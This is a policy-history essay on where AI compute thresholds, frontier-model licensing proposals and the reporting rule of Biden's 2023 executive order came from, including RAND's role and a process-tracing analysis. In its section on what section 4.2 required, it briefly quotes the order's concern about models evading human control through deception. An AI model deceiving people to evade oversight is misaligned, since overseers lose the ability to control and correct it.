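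- The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data and settings, so that inspectors can confirm that the run would have produced the snapshots.
- Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can secretly collect enough of them for a large run.

Inspectors then examine a random sample of the chips. Shavit listed total training compute first among the properties they could check, and suggested that governments might require reports on large runs or ban some of them. His example rule applies to models trained with "greater than X FLOPs", but he did not choose a number for X and left finding a principled way to set thresholds to future research.

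The work behind compute thresholds came from several sources rather than one long, donor-funded campaign. Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI and later Epoch, but for their general work. Two of the main contributions came from a company that was building the models. Hwang had no obvious link to AI safety donors, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor much more than compute. Still, by March 2023 officials could draw on a unit of measurement, a body of data and a method of enforcement, and lacked only a number for the threshold.

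### Chip research and the export controls of October 2022

Officials had already set numerical limits on computing power for chips, though not for models. On 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the Commerce Department restricted the sale of advanced chips to China.

The rule applied to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version with slower connections, and the department tightened the rule a year later.

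That episode shows how easily a company can design a product to fall just below a threshold. Nvidia's customers only had to accept slower connections. Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold on training compute is harder to evade, since a developer who uses less compute usually gets a weaker model.

CSET had studied the hardware since its early days. In 2020 its researchers Saif Khan and Alexander Mann published a guide to AI chips that explained why some are better for training models and others for running them. CSET's Ben Buchanan then went to work at the White House, and the Washington Examiner quotes a Semafor description of him as "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions. This is probably the strongest sign that the field's preparation affected American policy before interest surged in 2023.

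It is weaker evidence about the effect of AI safety ideas. As Shavit notes, the department was partly worried that China would use the chips to develop weapons or abuse human rights. It did not cite the danger of losing control of AI as a reason for the controls. The United States had also restricted computer exports by speed since the Cold War, so officials had little need for a new institute to suggest numerical limits. CSET may have helped them decide which chips mattered for AI.

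The controls mattered for compute thresholds mainly because they made chips a national security issue. Once a government wants to know where the most advanced chips are, it is closer to asking what companies train on them.

### Who chose the numbers

The earliest specific threshold that Pistillo and colleagues cite comes from Jason Matheny, by then the head of RAND. On 19 April 2023 he suggested to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that developers should report any training run of more than 10^27 operations. That was nearly 50 times Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. At Clark's prices, such a run would have cost about a billion dollars.

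Large companies soon endorsed the general idea. On 22 May OpenAI suggested that governance of superintelligence could start from a threshold for capability or for "resources like compute". Three days later Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today" for deciding which models to regulate. In July the law professor Gillian Hadfield and her co-authors called for a national registry of large models, which they thought should cover models slightly more capable than GPT-4.

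Several proposals with numbers followed in the autumn.

| Date in 2023 | Source | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April | Jason Matheny, RAND | 10^27 | Developers report the training run |
| September | Jeff Alstott, RAND | 10^26 | Starting point for federal oversight |
| September | The Future Society, a nonprofit | 10^26 | Possible ban on development |
| 18 October | Campaign for AI Safety | 10^24 | Ban on training |
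| 30 October | Biden's executive order | 10^26, or 10^23 for biology | Developers report to the government |
| 31 October | Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | 10^24 | Moratorium |
| December | EU negotiators | 10^25 | Extra duties for the developer |

The highest threshold in the table is a thousand times the lowest, excluding the order's separate threshold for biological models. The thresholds differ largely because the people who proposed them had different aims. Those who wanted to stop development chose 10^24, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, while those who wanted advance warning of unfamiliar models chose a threshold higher than the compute used for any model at the time.

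*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), the paper that GovAI's researchers helped write, explains the reasoning behind 10^26 in an appendix. No general model so far appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, so a regulator could exempt every model below that figure. A training run of that size would also cost around $100 million in compute, far more than a university could pay. The appendix gives the number as an example and makes no definite recommendation. The paper first came out in July, but the version with this appendix is dated 7 November, a week after Biden signed the order, so it doesn't show that the order took its number from the paper.

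Alstott's testimony of 19 September is better evidence, because it gave the same number six weeks before the order. He and Matheny both worked at RAND, whose staff helped draft parts of the order. But two people could easily have chosen 10^26 independently, since it was the lowest power of ten that exempted GPT-4 and everything weaker. The threshold for biological models would be more distinctive evidence, because none of the earlier proposals in the table includes it.

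The threshold number does not seem to have come out of years of research. Five months apart, two colleagues at RAND gave the Senate figures that differed by a factor of ten. Earlier work had supplied the unit, the data and several of the people who used them, but the people choosing a threshold in 2023 still had to make a judgement in a hurry.

For the Bletchley summit, the British government defined frontier AI without a numerical threshold, as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. It said this covered the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Such a definition is enough for a declaration, but developers who have to comply with a law need a more precise one.

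The EU's threshold apparently fell during negotiations. Pistillo and colleagues cite reports by the news site Euractiv suggesting that the European Commission considered a threshold above 10^26 in November. Negotiators settled on 10^25 in December. They wanted to cover the most capable models already in use, whereas the American order was meant for the next generation. This makes the EU's threshold hard to explain as a copy of the American one, though both governments used the same unit.

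### Better algorithms and training after training

Compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. As researchers improve their algorithms, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will miss more and more dangerous models. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) makes this case against the American and European thresholds, and argues that even small models trained on small datasets can set a new frontier. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told the Associated Press that the measure had emerged in "good faith" but was already becoming obsolete.

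Supporters of thresholds had foreseen this. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests using a formula to lower the threshold over time. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the 10^26 threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a few systems.

Both adjustments are reasonable, but they serve different purposes. A government that wants to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If it wants to watch only the most advanced developers, it has to raise the threshold, because chips get cheaper and more companies can afford large runs. Heim and Koessler report that the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. Unless lawmakers state their purpose, nobody can tell whether an old threshold has become too high or too low.

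A second weakness is that a model can become much more capable after its main training run, called pre-training, with little extra compute. Further training and other techniques can improve it as much as 5 to 20 times more pre-training compute would, while usually adding only about 1% to the original number of operations. A model could therefore stay just under a threshold and still end up as capable as one that had passed it by a wide margin. If the developer released the model for anyone to modify, someone else could make these improvements.

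In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training compute and setting the threshold up to ten times lower as a safety margin. Counting later compute would mean measuring again each time somebody adapted the model. They also expected pre-training to remain critical to a model's abilities for the foreseeable future. That assumption has held up poorly, because companies have since released reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to training after pre-training and to the extra compute they use while answering. A threshold based on pre-training alone now misses a larger part of what makes a model capable.

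### Are the numbers arbitrary?

*Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the order's 10^26 threshold arbitrary. Sara Hooker, who led the nonprofit research arm of the AI company Cohere, wrote in July 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such numbers as a proxy for risk. She considered the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

LawAI, the legal research institute where most of Pistillo's co-authors worked, compared thresholds to speed limits in its comments on a draft report about AI policy in California. A limit of 65 miles per hour is no more natural than one of 66, but drivers need to know what the limit is. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to drawing a line at all, but a weaker one to Hooker. Governments can use accident records to decide between 65 and 75, but they had no comparable record for AI models when they chose between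 10^25 and 10^26.

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, had a more practical defence. His bill set the threshold at 10^26 to exclude the existing public models, which had already been tested for highly hazardous capabilities. On this view, the number marks the limit of what people have experience with, rather than the point where danger begins, and it should change as they gain more experience.

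Biden's order let developers train models above the threshold of 10^26 operations, but they had to inform the government, report how they protected the model from theft and share the results of safety tests. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked in 2024 what would happen if 10^26 operations was "the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer". His objection has more force against Miotti and Wasil's moratorium than against the order.

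Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, conceded to the Associated Press that the thresholds were "not capturing exactly what we want them to capture", but he thought this was a poor argument for governments doing nothing. Heim and Koessler defend compute as the best first filter among imperfect ones. Risk estimates and tests of ability would be more accurate, but officials cannot use either early enough to decide which developers must report before training. Critics who show that small models can be dangerous would still have to offer another measure that is available that early.

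### The thresholds in law in October 2026

The thresholds in Biden's order lapsed when President Trump revoked it. The thresholds still in force come from the EU and American states.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The count includes operations used for fine-tuning and for producing artificial training data, contrary to Heim and Koessler's advice. A developer can try to show that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold or change it.

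In California, Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, set a threshold of 10^26 operations and later added a minimum cost of $100 million. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower law by Wiener, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It also uses the 10^26 threshold and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so falling computing prices alone would not subject a small company to them.

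New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The act is law but does not bind developers until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

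## Where the proposal to license frontier models came from

A compute threshold decides which models a rule covers, but not what their developers have to do. The most demanding requirement that senators considered in 2023 was licensing, which would make developers of frontier models get permission first. Lawyers outside the AI safety community had proposed similar schemes for algorithms by 2016, but the versions that reached Congress in 2023 seem to have been new. As of October 2026, no American law required such a licence.

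### How licensing differs from other rules

In 2023 people often asked for licensing, reporting and audits in the same speech, although they place very different demands on a company.

| Rule | What it requires | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Telling the government who you are and what you have | Americans who hold certain dangerous germs must register with the government |
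| Reporting | Regularly disclosing specified information | Listed companies publish annual and quarterly accounts |
| Audit | Letting an outsider check whether you meet a standard | After a factory collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, American clothing retailers had their suppliers' factories inspected |
| Liability | Paying for harm you cause | A carmaker pays damages to people whom its faulty brakes injure |
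| Licensing | Getting permission first, and keeping it | A company may not sell a new medicine until the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it |

Most of these examples come from *Frontier AI Regulation* and from Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Only licensing makes a company wait for a decision. A licence usually brings other duties too, since the holder has to keep following the rules and the government can revoke the licence.

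### Proposals before ChatGPT

In March 2016, Andrew Tutt, a US Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed licensing for algorithms. His essay, *An FDA For Algorithms* (2016), opened with a Google self-driving car that had hit a bus three weeks earlier. A law review published the full version as *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). Under his plan, nobody could sell or distribute certain complex and dangerous algorithms until a federal agency had approved them. The developer would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, the same test that applies to medicines, and that there were adequate measures against misuse.

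Tutt thought lawsuits and criminal law would not be enough, because even the makers of a learning algorithm may be unable to predict or explain its mistakes. His example was Watson, the IBM system that beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. IBM's engineers could suggest several reasons but were not sure of any. If a similar mistake happened in a car or a hospital, a court would struggle to decide who was at fault, and its ruling would come only after someone had been hurt.

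Tutt credited the law professor Ryan Calo, who had proposed a federal robotics commission in 2014. He also cited Yudkowsky once, on how little machine minds need to resemble human ones, so he had read at least some of the AI safety literature. But he was mostly concerned with cars, medical diagnosis and the power grid, and he modeled his solution on the regulation of medicines.

Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, also proposed a federal AI agency in 2016, but he made its approval optional. To encourage companies to seek certification, he proposed limiting their liability for harm caused by certified systems. A company could still sell an uncertified system, but it would face strict liability, which means that victims would not have to prove negligence.

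Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal had the closest ties to AI safety. Clark was then at OpenAI, and Hadfield, a law professor in Toronto, was affiliated with both OpenAI and the Berkeley centre that Russell had founded. They wanted the government to license private regulators instead of AI developers.

In their scheme, a government might set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Every carmaker would have to hire a private regulator, and the regulators would compete for their business. The government could revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients had too many accidents. Officials would supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and the regulators could pay for technical staff whom governments struggle to hire.

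Clark and Hadfield admitted that a regulator might go easy on its customers. They cited the credit rating agencies, whose failures contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. They also warned that competition between regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies made a particular kind of AI. This was a serious weakness for frontier models, which very few companies could build in 2023. Clark and Hadfield restated the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

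The legal literature already contained a detailed case for licensing algorithms when ChatGPT appeared. AI safety donors had little to do with it, and the best-known proposal from people close to them would not have required developers to get a license.

### RAND in April 2023

Congressional staffers received a licensing proposal from RAND's Jeff Alstott before Altman asked for licensing. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that on 19 April Alstott emailed the detailed proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by eBay's creator. He wanted Congress to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems, and said he had already shared the document with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the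 public internet.

RAND confirmed the email and said Alstott had asked for discretion because the draft was not final. That suggests he wrote it in the months after ChatGPT's release, though he could have had the idea earlier. Either way, he gave congressional staff a detailed proposal four weeks before the hearing that made licensing widely known.

That morning, Alstott's boss, Jason Matheny, testified to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee. In his written statement, Matheny asked the Defense Department to use an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to make companies report large training runs, large models and clusters of more than about 1,000 AI chips. The statement did not include a request for licences for AI models.

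Matheny went further when he spoke. *Frontier AI Regulation* quotes him as calling for "a licensing regime" and for a ban on freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. In the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he also replies to Senator Mike Rounds, a pilot who had compared AI to an autopilot. Matheny said that AI systems were "co-pilots in training" and that the country needed a licensing regime so they could earn a pilot's licence. Licensing was an ambition he described more loosely than his reporting proposal, which he had prepared in detail.

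The chairman, Joe Manchin, asked the witnesses to gather ideas for regulation within 30 to 60 days so that lawmakers could start drafting, the government technology site MeriTalk reported. In Kingdon's terms, the policy window was open, and anyone with a draft ready had an advantage, even if it was only weeks old.

### Altman's request in May

On 16 May Altman proposed to Blumenthal's subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted safety tests and independent audits. Gary Marcus suggested a regime like the FDA's for large-scale deployment. IBM's Christina Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

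The senators were unusually receptive. The law firm Pillsbury listed three Democrats and a Republican as supporters of a federal AI agency: Richard Durbin, Peter Welch, Cory Booker and Lindsey Graham. Researchers at CNAS, the think tank where Open Philanthropy had funded some of the AI work, had comments ready for journalists the next day (CNAS, 2023). This is a small but clear example of how it helps to have experts already in place.

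Semafor (2023) pointed out that Altman and OpenAI had been publishing on regulation for almost a decade. But Clark and Hadfield's paper, one of the most detailed on the subject from OpenAI, had proposed putting private regulators between the government and the companies. Altman asked for something simpler and stricter. His request was influential because ChatGPT had made senators want his opinion.

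### *Frontier AI Regulation* in July

The most thorough case for licensing frontier models, *Frontier AI Regulation*, came out in July. It has 24 authors, led by Markus Anderljung of GovAI. Three of the six main authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the other three listed GovAI or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience among their employers. The remaining authors included people from Microsoft, CNAS, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and several universities. Not all of them endorsed every claim.

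They proposed three building blocks for regulation:

- **Standards.** Governments, companies, academics and consumer representatives would work out what safe development requires.
- **Visibility.** Developers would register and report to a regulator, and the law would protect employees who disclosed dangers.
- **Compliance.** Governments could rely on voluntary certification, give a regulator the power to impose fines, or require licences.

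Licensing was one option within the third building block. Anderljung and his co-authors thought only the highest-risk work could justify it, and only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules seemed inadequate. They warned that licensing the AI systems of the time could be too burdensome. They were considerably more cautious about licensing than Altman had been in his testimony two months earlier.

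They also explained that permission to release a model might come too late, because someone could steal the model or its developer could use it internally before its release. They therefore considered a second licence, for development, and compared it to the certificate an experimental aircraft needs before anyone can test it. To get the development licence, a developer might have to protect its models from theft and assess the risks before each new training run.

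Anderljung's group wrote all this after ChatGPT's release, but they could do so partly because earlier funding had built the institutes and brought the people together. In their acknowledgements, they thank Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, Helen Toner of CSET, Paul Scharre of CNAS and Hadrien Pouget, one of Open Philanthropy's first fellows. They also thank people outside this circle. It would have been hard to assemble such a group in a few months if its members had not already known one another. If the field had been preparing for longer, however, it might have published the paper before the Senate asked for ideas.

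### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework in September

In early September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework for an AI law. An independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. The senators also wanted people to be able to sue AI companies for harm.

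A few days later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified in favour of licensing. He agreed with Blumenthal that a federal agency was needed to license high-risk AI, according to Communications Daily's *Blumenthal, Microsoft President Agreed on Need for AI Licensing* (2023). Meanwhile, Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post.

The framework resembles what Altman had requested at Blumenthal's own hearing, so the senators could have got the idea from him. It also departs from the AI safety community's main proposals. The senators named GPT-4 as an example of what they wanted to cover, whereas Anderljung's group would have spared existing models. The framework also covered facial recognition, which was mainly a concern of civil rights groups. Alstott may have given his draft to the two senators' staff, but Bordelon did not report which offices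 were among the 40. There is good evidence that people from the community promoted licensing in Congress, but very little that they wrote the version the senators adopted.

### Would licensing protect large companies?

Deborah Raji objected to licensing as well as to the focus on extinction. She thought only some companies could comply, so licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Suresh Venkatasubramanian agreed that limits on who may work on risky AI would favour today's leading companies.

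Mike Levine replied for Open Philanthropy that the costs would fall on those same companies, while start-ups and independent researchers who built less dangerous systems would be exempt.

Levine is right about companies that never intend to build a frontier model. Raji is concerned about those that want to catch up with the leaders and would face the cost of a licence just as they became serious competitors. But a training run at the threshold in Biden's order would have cost about $100 million. A company that can afford this can probably also afford lawyers and safety tests, so the cost of compliance alone would not keep many rivals out.

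Delays and restrictions on release could protect the leading companies more. If a regulator took a year to decide on a licence, existing products would face no new competition from the applicant during that year. Matheny's proposed ban on freely sharing the most capable models would also hurt small companies that build on models others give away. Anderljung's group recognised the value of open models, but argued that developers might have to hold back the most dangerous ones until they could release them safely.

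Licensing can also help large companies if the regulator comes to depend on them, which economists call regulatory capture. A new agency would have few experts and would get much of its information from the companies. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, warned that an FDA for AI could turn into "check-box certification" and be open to capture. Anderljung's group had also seen this danger and suggested a waiting period before officials could work for companies they had regulated, and subsidies to help small developers comply.

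The companies' positions do not settle the argument. OpenAI and Microsoft both supported licensing, but Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. IBM opposed a new agency, and Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, opposed licensing, which he saw as a way of "picking winners".

Clark's opposition counts against the view that licensing was the AI safety community's plan, because Clark and Anthropic's other founders were as close to that community as anyone in the industry. His view was also consistent with his earlier paper with Hadfield, which proposed that the government license regulators and let companies choose between them. Alstott, Matheny and Scharre favoured licensing companies, while Anderljung's group would have kept it in reserve.

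Critics later accused milder rules of protecting incumbents too. Biden's order required no licence, but Ted Cruz complained in a letter to Matheny that it would "protect powerful and established AI companies". The Senate Commerce Committee published the letter in September 2024.

### Why no licensing law followed

By October 2026, Congress had not enacted the Blumenthal-Hawley framework or any other plan to license frontier models. The California and New York laws on frontier models impose duties on developers but do not require them to get a licence. Even SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, would not have required one.

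Public opposition probably does not explain why licensing failed. *Frontier AI Regulation* cites two polls in which 52% and 70% of Americans supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance. A bipartisan pair of senators, the industry's most famous executive and several well-placed experts also supported licensing. Its failure suggests that a ready proposal and good access to policymakers are not enough to make policy.

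Licensing had two disadvantages. It probably required Congress to pass a law and create or empower an agency, which gave opponents many opportunities to stop it. It also lacked the kind of accepted tests that let the FDA refuse a medicine that is unsafe or doesn't work. Anderljung's group admitted that no comparable tests existed for the dangerous abilities of frontier models, and gave this as a reason not to rush. An AI agency that opened in 2024 would have struggled to decide which models to refuse.

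The failure of licensing is evidence that both the proudest and the most alarmed accounts of the community's influence are exaggerated. Its members had presented the proposal to dozens of congressional staffers and testified for it, but did not get it. Years of field-building had produced people who could argue for licensing, but not the tests needed to make it workable. Matheny's written request of 19 April was much more modest. He asked that companies report on their largest models under an existing law, so the president could act on the request without Congress.

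## How the reporting rule in Biden's executive order was written

Six months after Matheny asked senators to make reports on large AI models mandatory, Biden ordered a very similar requirement. Section 4.2 of his executive order required developers to tell the government about their largest models and about the computers that train them. This is the best-documented test of the claim that field-building prepared the ground for 2023, because the request and the order are both public and RAND has acknowledged helping with the drafting.

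### What section 4.2 required

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the full text of the order, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to develop them. These are broadly useful models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could also seriously threaten security, such as by helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception.

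Companies had to keep the government informed about:

- the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and how they protected these from theft
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and flaws, and what the company had done about them

Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

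Until the department set its own conditions, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The limit for clusters was 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that limit would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, and about a month at 40% of full speed, the rate Clark assumed in his cost estimate. Whoever chose the two limits may well have meant them to match.

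Biden could impose all this without Congress because he relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were among the companies affected, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that compulsory disclosure stretched the Act. *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that a White House spokesperson said the duty was enforceable.

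Another part of section 4.2 required the department to propose rules for companies that rent out computing power. These companies would have to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a very large model, and foreign resellers of their services would have to check who their customers were. Biden used a different law for this part, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (Mondaq, 2023).

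The reporting duty was milder than licensing. The law firm Covington advised in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the duties might not affect most AI systems, though the department had discretion to extend them.

### How process tracing works

Nobody can rerun 2023 without RAND to see whether the order would have come out differently. Political scientists who study single cases often face this problem, and many use process tracing, which means breaking a causal claim into steps, working out what evidence each step should have left, and looking for it.

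If RAND's staff shaped section 4.2, they must have been in touch with the White House before Biden signed the order. Researchers call this a hoop test, which a claim must pass to survive. Passing this one proves little, since dozens of other groups were also in touch with the White House that year.

Researchers use the term "smoking gun" for evidence that is unlikely to exist unless the claim is true. An example would be a RAND draft that contained the wording of section 4.2 and was dated before the White House had its own text. Finding one would almost prove the claim, but failing to find one would not refute it, because the public rarely sees such drafts.

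Bayes' rule expresses the same reasoning in numbers:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely someone thought the claim was to be true, relative to false, before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that RAND supplied the main features of section 4.2, which means odds of 1 to 4. They then learn that RAND admits it made recommendations. The probability of this admission is 90% if RAND supplied the main features and 30% if it did not, because the White House could have ignored its advice. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 4, or about 43%.

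Now suppose they look for a draft that they think they have a 20% chance of finding if the claim is true and a 1% chance if it is false. If they find it, the likelihood ratio is 20 and the odds rise to 15 to 1, or a probability of 94%. If they don't, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.99, or about 0.81, and their belief falls only from 43% to 38%.

Many details that look suggestive are about equally likely under competing explanations of how the rule was written, so they provide little evidence for any of them. For example, Morrison Foerster noticed that the order's temporary thresholds do not expressly require a model to be a dual-use foundation model. One person may have written the definition and another the thresholds, but a single hurried office could easily have produced the same mismatch.

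Multiplying the ratios for two pieces of evidence is also a mistake when one merely repeats the other, and much of what people say about RAND's role goes back to a single article.

### What RAND said and what Politico reported

Bordelon's article appeared in Politico in December 2023, about six weeks after the order. Ted Cruz summarised it in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. According to Cruz's summary, Bordelon reported that RAND's senior information scientist and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. Alstott had given "senior information scientist" as his job title when he testified.

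RAND described a smaller role. According to Cruz's letter, a spokesperson said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some of the provisions. Both accounts can be true, because a recommendation may take the form of draft text, and the White House could have rewritten whatever it received. RAND had good reason to play down its role by then, since the article's headline tied it to tech billionaires. Its admission is therefore strong evidence that its staff at least advised the White House on provisions of the order before Biden signed it.

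Matheny had made a similar claim before the controversy began. At an internal meeting in October 2023, he said that RAND's analyses had informed both new export restrictions and "a key executive action" that the White House was due to take the following week, the Washington Examiner reported. He was talking to his own staff, so he had less reason to choose his words for donors or journalists. But the head of a research organisation has reason to tell staff that their work matters, and analyses can inform an order without supplying any of its text.

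Cruz's letter goes beyond that remark by claiming that Matheny had "openly admitted" that RAND helped draft the order. The words the Washington Examiner quotes do not mention drafting, and they were not public when Matheny spoke them.

RAND's involvement thus passes the hoop test. The written drafts Politico described would come close to a smoking gun if someone published them along with the White House's earlier versions. Without those documents, it remains possible that RAND sent text that officials used only where it agreed with their own plans.

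Alstott's background gave officials good reason to consult him. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), his testimony of 19 September, describes two earlier jobs at the White House, one as director for technology and national security at the National Security Council. Before that, he had managed research on AI and biosecurity for the intelligence community. His old colleagues could have called him whether or not any donor had paid for AI safety work at RAND.

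### Cruz's claim about the six recommendations

Alstott ended his testimony with six recommendations, and Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six". Both texts are public, so anyone can check.

| What Alstott recommended | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced chips should report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Owners report large clusters, and proposed rules cover foreign cloud customers | Partial |
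| Developers should protect models from theft, perhaps from 10^26 operations upwards | Developers above 10^26 operations report how they protect their models | Partial, with the same number |
| Independent assessors should judge whether a model threatens national security, and unsafe models could be held back | Developers report the results of red-team tests | Weak |
| Companies and agencies should have a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | An advisory board on AI gives the Department of Homeland Security advice and information | Very weak |
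| Sellers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it should check their customers' identities | A framework encourages screening of customers, and recipients of federal research money must buy from sellers that follow it | Partial |
| Synthetic DNA above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, should be screened for dangerous sequences | The same framework covers screening of sequences | Partial |

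The order covers the subjects of at least five recommendations but adopts none of them in full. Cruz's sentence is defensible only if "captures" means covering the same subject.

The most revealing difference is in the third recommendation, where Alstott proposed something close to licensing and compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. Section 4.2 provides for no independent review and no power to stop a model. If RAND did supply drafts of this section, either officials weakened RAND's most ambitious idea or RAND's staff left it out because they knew an executive order could not easily create such a power.

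The limits on clusters differ as well. Reaching the order's limit of 10^20 operations per second takes about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, five times as many as in Alstott's example and 50 times as many as in Matheny's April request. The figure therefore can't have been simply copied from RAND's public testimony.

The number 10^26 does match, but the only other obvious choice was 10^27, so the match has a likelihood ratio of at most about two.

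Alstott's testimony and the order both address biological risks. He said existing models could already help terrorists and other non-state actors carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics, though he cited no test that showed this. Two of his six recommendations concern synthetic DNA, and the order devotes about a page and a half to it. Most people wouldn't expect that subject in an AI law, so this overlap is more distinctive than the number 10^26. But biosecurity experts outside RAND also wanted synthetic DNA screening, and the order refers to existing government guidance on it.

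Alstott's testimony also came too late to show whether he influenced the drafters or they influenced him. He testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, and work on it had been under way since the summer. Someone advising the drafters in September could just as easily have been describing their plans as supplying them. Parts of the order were also known before Biden signed it. In its October newsletter, the law firm Akin (2023) told readers to expect a requirement that cloud providers track customers who seemed to be developing AI.

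### Matheny's request of April 2023

Matheny's written statement of 19 April is better evidence because he submitted it more than six months before the order and before any reported work on its text. Alstott noted that his own testimony built on what Matheny had already told Congress.

In March 2023, Matheny told the Senate's homeland security committee that assessing AI required expertise concentrated in private companies (*Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny, 2023). In April, he warned another committee that large models could help people develop "very capable cyber weapons, very capable biological weapons" (*AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn*, FCW, 2023). He proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs, models and clusters.

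The order used the same Act to require reports on the same three things. A Korean War statute is not an obvious way to regulate chatbots, and some lawyers and economists thought it was the wrong way. Two groups would be unlikely to choose it independently for the same reports.

But the order may still resemble Matheny's request by coincidence. Any White House lawyer who wanted to make companies disclose information without a new act of Congress would have had few laws to choose from. Matheny had also worked in the White House until June 2022 and may have picked up the idea there, in which case the order and his request would have a common source. The details differ too, since Matheny wanted the Defense Department to collect the reports and suggested a threshold of 10^27.

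The April statement is still the strongest public evidence for the claim that people in the AI safety community influenced a specific provision. It is consistent with Politico's report about drafts, but the two are not fully independent, because a reporter who knew about the statement would have had a reason to look into RAND.

### The White House's own staff

Officials give most of the credit for the order to the president and his senior staff. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told Fortune (2023) that Biden had been "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog. His Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, and his science advisers discussed it at two more. Four days before he announced the order, he spent 70 minutes on a final review of it.

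Barack Obama also took part. The Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months to shape the White House's AI approach* reports that he and Biden discussed AI in June 2023, and that Obama then joined conversations with the chief of staff, the national security adviser and Reed. ABC News' *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order* adds that Obama consulted company leaders, civil society groups and academics, and quotes an official who said Biden was involved at every turn.

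These accounts are good evidence that the White House wanted an order for its own reasons and did not need RAND to persuade it. They are weaker evidence of where section 4.2 came from. A president alarmed by fake pictures of his dog might demand labels on AI images, but he is unlikely to think of a reporting threshold for data centres. Someone with technical knowledge, inside or outside the government, had to propose that.

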